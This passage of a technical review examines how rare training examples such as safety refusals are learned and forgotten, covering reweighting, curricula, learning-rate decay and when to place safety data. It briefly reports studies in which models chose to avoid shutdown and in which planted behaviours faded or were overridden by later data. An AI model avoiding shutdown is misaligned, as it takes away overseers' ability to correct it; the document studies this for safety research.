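Most of these methods also require developers to know which group each example belongs to. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method, is one attempt to avoid this. It trains one network, finds the examples that network gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, well above ordinary training but below group DRO. It still used group labels to choose its settings, as Kirichenko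 and colleagues say virtually all such methods do. It would also tend to give more weight to mislabelled examples, not just rare ones.

Improving performance for a minority usually lowers average accuracy somewhat. Retraining the last layer lowered it from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. That may be worthwhile for safety-critical cases. But if the model can't distinguish the groups, reweighting only changes the compromise applied to everyone. Multiplying the screen-reader user's votes by 9,999 would make a reward model score tables and plain sentences equally for all users.

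### Balancing the parts of an answer

Developers can also apply the idea within each training example. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, divide the tokens of an answer into groups by their role. In one dataset of questions about housing law, citations made up 81% of the total weight in the loss, while the yes-or-no answers made up only 5%. Their method gives a group with $n_c$ tokens a share of the loss equal to

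$$\frac{n_c^{\alpha}}{\sum_k n_k^{\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary fine-tuning, and at $\alpha = 0$ every group has an equal share. On the housing questions, equal shares raised Qwen3.5-9B-Base's score from 0.65 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. Training only on the answers improved them equally, but the model's recall of citations fell from 98% to 38%.

Heimann and Jacob then tested whether the method also protects refusals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems in which the final answer makes up about 5% of the tokens. The training data contained no refusals, so the experiment measured forgetting rather than learning from rare examples.

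| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning ($\alpha=1$) | 81.0% | 7.3% | 68.4% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 82.9% | 7.8% | 67.8% |
| Equal shares ($\alpha=0$) | 85.7% | 10.2% | 67.4% |
| $\alpha=-0.5$ | 89.2% | 11.3% | 64.8% |

Equal shares recovered about a third of the lost refusals with almost no loss of mathematics accuracy, and refusals of harmful requests rose in all five repetitions. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from 73.7 to 75.5 points, and Heimann and Jacob argue that this shows the model became better at distinguishing the two.

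That conclusion is doubtful, because greater reluctance alone can widen the gap. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score passes a threshold, and the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with equal spread. If the ordinarily fine-tuned model lowered its threshold until it refused 10.2% of harmless requests, it would refuse 85.6% of harmful ones, close to the 85.7% measured for equal shares. At $\alpha = -0.5$, the measured rate was about two points higher than this calculation predicts, but results varied by about four points between repetitions.

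The experiment doesn't isolate noise either, since reweighting tokens changes the average gradient. Equal shares might, for example, have moved the parameters less in directions that affect refusals.

The method also depends on finding the right groups. On the housing questions, groupings that used no information about the tokens' roles achieved at most a third of the improvement, while one produced by a language model achieved 85%. A token-level version of group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when it used its own automatic groups, but much better when it used groups based on roles.

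Giving useful content and boilerplate equal shares of the weight would probably not help with the datasets that reduce refusals most. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Useful content already makes up most of each Alpaca response, so equal shares would shift weight towards the boilerplate.

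## When in training to show rare examples

A developer with a fixed number of painkiller refusals can still choose when in training to show them to the model. Training on other data between exposures erases part of what the model has learned, so the order and spacing of the refusals can change the result.

### A simple forgetting model

As an illustration, suppose each exposure to a refusal adds one unit of learning, and every training step removes 1% of whatever has built up. If a refusal arrives every $n$ steps, the level just after an exposure settles at

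$$\frac{1}{1-0.99^n}$$

With batches of 256, a one-in-10,000 example appears about every 39 steps, and the level settles at about 3.1 units. An example ten times rarer appears every 390 steps, and the level stays near 1.0 because the effect of one exposure has almost entirely faded before the next.

Without forgetting, 100 exposures would add 100 units at either spacing. If the model forgets between exposures, the level eventually stops rising, and longer training on the same mixture doesn't raise it further. The level then depends on the share of refusals in the data as well as their number.

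In this model, a fixed number of refusals has the most effect left after training if they are all shown at the end. Ten refusals in the last ten steps leave 9.6 units. Ten spaced 39 steps apart, with the last in the final step, leave 3.0, and ten at the start of a 10,000-step run leave almost none.

In practice, the rate of forgetting changes over time. *FOREVER* (2026) measured forgetting in a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it learned new tasks. The model's loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times as fast at first as it did later. Some of what a model learns from a rare example may therefore last much longer than the 1% rule implies.

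### How fast models forget facts

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured forgetting directly. They resumed pretraining OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government on Mars. The model saw 40 passages ten times each, word for word, at intervals of 100 steps. It saw another 40 ten times each, reworded, and a third set of 40 only once.

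The probability of the correct facts jumped after each exposure and then fell, and the next exposure built on what was left. In the 7-billion-parameter model, each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure removed a roughly constant share of the peak gain. Chang and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the number of steps at which none of the gain would remain, which they call the learnability threshold. If a fact's exposures were further apart than this, their gains would never accumulate.

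The table gives their estimates for recall of the identical passages, starting from a checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens. The last two rows convert the thresholds from tokens.

| | Batches of 2,048 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain lost per tenfold increase in steps | 25 points | 31 points |
| Threshold in tokens | 105 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Threshold in steps | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| Rarest learnable passage | one in 51 million sequences | one in 1.4 million sequences |

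The threshold is 37 times shorter in tokens with small batches, and Chang and colleagues conclude that large batches protect against forgetting. But the small-batch runs took 16 times as many steps for the same amount of text, and the threshold is only 2.3 times shorter in steps. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the number of updates between exposures. Gradient noise might explain the rest, although restarting the optimizer from scratch in the small-batch runs could also have contributed.

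Both thresholds are extrapolations, since the runs continued for only about 1,500 steps after the exposures ended, but a one-in-10,000 refusal is about 140 times as common as even the stricter threshold requires. Forgetting between exposures probably won't stop a model from learning the refusal in pretraining, unless training on ordinary painkiller questions makes the model forget it much faster than training on web text makes it forget facts about Mars. Souly and colleagues found that the behaviours they planted faded, which suggests that a later training stage with no refusals is a bigger danger.

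Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than reworded ones, but those gains mostly faded faster, and the two groups ended at similar levels. Rewording also nearly closed the gap between recalling a sentence and recognizing a paraphrase of it. A developer who wants to show a refusal ten times would therefore lose little by wording it differently each time.

The gain from each exposure was no larger late in pretraining than early on, so there was no sign that a model needs more pretraining before it can learn a new fact. The gain was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one.

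### What the model learns next

Retention also depends on later training data. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* taught a model one fact and then ten others, presenting each fact either as one repeated statement or through varied examples.

| How the model learned the first fact | Recall after ten facts taught by repetition | Recall after ten facts taught by varied examples |
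|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Retention of the first fact hardly depended on how the model learned it, but changed about fivefold depending on how the model learned the later ones. A model could still quickly forget a carefully written set of refusals if the next dataset is repetitive.

The learning rate of the later stage also affects how much a model forgets. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English, then on Spanish at different learning rates until they reached the same Spanish loss. A lower learning rate in the Spanish stage preserved more English but took more steps. Replay, which mixes material resembling the earlier data into the later training, allowed a high learning rate with much less forgetting.

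Replay can also focus on what the model is forgetting. *When to Review* (2026) borrows a scheduling rule from flashcard software and replays an example sooner if the model now predicts it badly. On questions about Wikipedia and code, this recovered older knowledge that plain continued training had lost. But as with group DRO, mislabelled examples could get too much influence.

### Easy, hard or uncertain examples

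Curriculum learning, which chooses the order of training data, traditionally starts with easy examples. Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum (2017), in *Active Bias*, compared this with favouring hard examples and proposed a third option, favouring examples about which the network is uncertain. One version weights each example by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability that the network has given the correct answer so far. Leaving out the small constants that keep any weight from reaching zero, the three approaches give these relative weights:

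| Average probability of the correct answer | Favour easy | Favour hard | Favour uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Favouring hard examples can speed up training on clean data, but it also amplifies the effect of label errors. Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum report that favouring uncertain examples cut test errors by 1% to 18% across six image and text datasets.

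Their method could easily give the painkiller refusal too little weight, though. A loss of 7.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.001, so the refusal would get about 1/270 of the weight of an example with a probability of 0.5. Its weight would rise only after ordinary training had made the model less certain of the wrong answer. The method treats a rare refusal that the model consistently gets wrong much like a labelling mistake. It also needs several passes through the data to estimate $\bar p$, so it suits fine-tuning better than pretraining.

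*When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) trained more than 25,000 models on four image datasets and found that ordering the examples didn't help in standard training. Starting with easy examples helped only when training time was short or labels were noisy. Both results are weak evidence about language-model pretraining, where the model has far longer to forget an early example.

### How learning-rate decay weakens late examples

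The forgetting model implies that valuable data should come last, but developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that the learning rate acts as a weight on each example. In their standard schedule it falls from 0.003 to 0.00001, so under plain SGD an example at the very end would move the parameters 1/300 as far as an example with the same gradient at the peak learning rate.

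They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted so that the highest-quality text came last. With a constant learning rate, sorting clearly lowered the loss on held-out high-quality text. This advantage shrank as the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower value. The table shows average scores on eight standard benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last |
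|---|---|---|
| Gradual decay throughout (cosine) | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then decay near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaging of the last six checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The differences are small, and benchmark scores and loss don't always improve together. Under cosine decay, for example, sorting raised the benchmark average but gave a worse loss than random order.

Gradient noise matters indirectly here, because developers lower the learning rate partly to reduce the effect of noise, and this also weakens the signal from whatever data come last. Averaging checkpoints reduces noise without shrinking the updates, which probably explains why it works well with sorted data. Another option is to decay the learning rate less. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, sorted data worked best with a final learning rate of about a third of the peak.

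Adding decay to the forgetting model shows why the best position may be slightly before the end. Suppose the gain from an exposure and the rate of forgetting are both proportional to the learning rate, which falls in a straight line to zero over 10,000 steps. An exposure $u$ steps before the end then leaves

$$\frac{u}{10{,}000}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.01\,u^2}{20{,}000}\right)$$

units, compared with about $0.99^u$ at a constant learning rate.

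| Steps before the end | Constant learning rate | Linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.061 |
| 2,000 | about 0 | 0.027 |

With decay, the best moment is 1,000 steps before the end. A refusal shown earlier fades, and one shown later barely registers.

Experiments show a similar pattern. *Straight to Zero* (2025) tested finished models on their own training batches in the original order. When the learning rate had decayed linearly to zero, loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the final phase. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) used the same kind of test to choose where to put high-quality data. The researchers tried inserting the data in different tenths of the run, and the best result came from the tenth where this loss was lowest. If the learning rate drops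 in steps, this point can come well before the end of training.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that added a fixed amount of mathematical text to continued pretraining on web text. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the learning rate was constant, saving it for the end gave the lower loss. The best schedules kept the learning rate high after introducing the mathematics and lowered it only during the last 10% to 40% of the training that included mathematics.

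*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) likewise found that more curated data in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate stayed constant until then, but slightly hurt under cosine decay. Decay may also be unhelpful if more training follows. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained without decay performed better after fine-tuning.

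In all these studies, the special data made up a large part of some batches. A single refusal among 10,000 examples has the same problem with a low learning rate, and it also competes with the other examples in its batch.

### Safety data at different stages of pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The safety material consisted of refusals, harmful web text rewritten to explain its dangers, and in some runs a tag that marks harmful passages. They introduced it at the start, or after 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model was trained only on safe text, without the safety material.

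With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% of training produced the safest models before fine-tuning, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, the model that started at 20% did best. With a generation method that discards continuations likely to lead to the harmful-content tag, starting at the beginning of training worked best.

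Models that started receiving safety material earlier also received more of it. Sam and colleagues note that more material didn't consistently make models safer, so amount alone can't explain the results. But every model that received the material kept receiving it until the end of training, so the experiment tested the effect of starting early but not whether that effect lasts without later safety data.

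Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested late placement on its own in *Alignment Pretraining*. They gave 6.9-billion-parameter models synthetic stories and articles about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. Without the synthetic documents, the model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Spreading about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents throughout training cut this to 9%.

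Adding only 500 million tokens in the last 1% of training had an even larger effect at first. But after identical fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained with documents throughout chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, and the model with late documents 15.2%. Late placement achieved nearly the same result with about a tenth of the data, and with one training run per condition, the two-point difference could easily be chance. The documents were also far from rare relative to the test questions, with about 2,800 for each question they covered.

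### Early exposure and later fine-tuning

A fair comparison of early and late placement keeps the total amount of special data the same. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) did this with text about music and a 135-million-parameter model. They divided one pass through the music data between pretraining and a later stage, then fine-tuned the model on chemistry. Saving all the music data for the later stage gave the best performance on music right after that stage. But after the chemistry training, models that had seen some of the music data during pretraining performed better on music than models that had seen it only in the later stage.

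The simple forgetting model can't produce this result, because in that model an early exposure always fades more than a late one. Feng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a two-layer linear network. If pretraining never activates a feature, its strength stays at zero in later training, much like the dead neurons Chen and colleagues describe in *Stochastic Collapse*. The network must then learn the music by altering features it also uses for other subjects, and the chemistry training alters them again. With early exposure, the network learns separate features for the music, which the chemistry data don't affect.

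This benefit may not extend to very rare examples. In the theory, a feature of strength $\beta$ that appears in a share $\alpha$ of the training data has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$, and the network learns the feature only if that product exceeds some threshold. At a share of one in 10,000, the feature would have to be very strong. The theory includes no gradient noise, so the obstacle is again a weak average signal.

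A small amount of contrary data later in training can also override what a model learned earlier. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with roughly 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about following a fictional charter for trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the most profitable choice also followed the charter. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%.

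So late examples that made up 2% of the fine-tuning data had more effect than over 2,000 times as much earlier text. Nothing in the other 98% contradicted them, so this was an easier case than the painkiller refusal. The early documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, the early documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

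For a developer with a few hundred painkiller refusals, it seems better to show most of them late in training, provided the learning rate is still high. Including some in pretraining might make the behaviour more durable, but the evidence for that comes from much larger sets of examples. It would be safer to save some for each later training stage and show them alongside ordinary painkiller questions, because later training can weaken a refusal whether the model learned it early or late.
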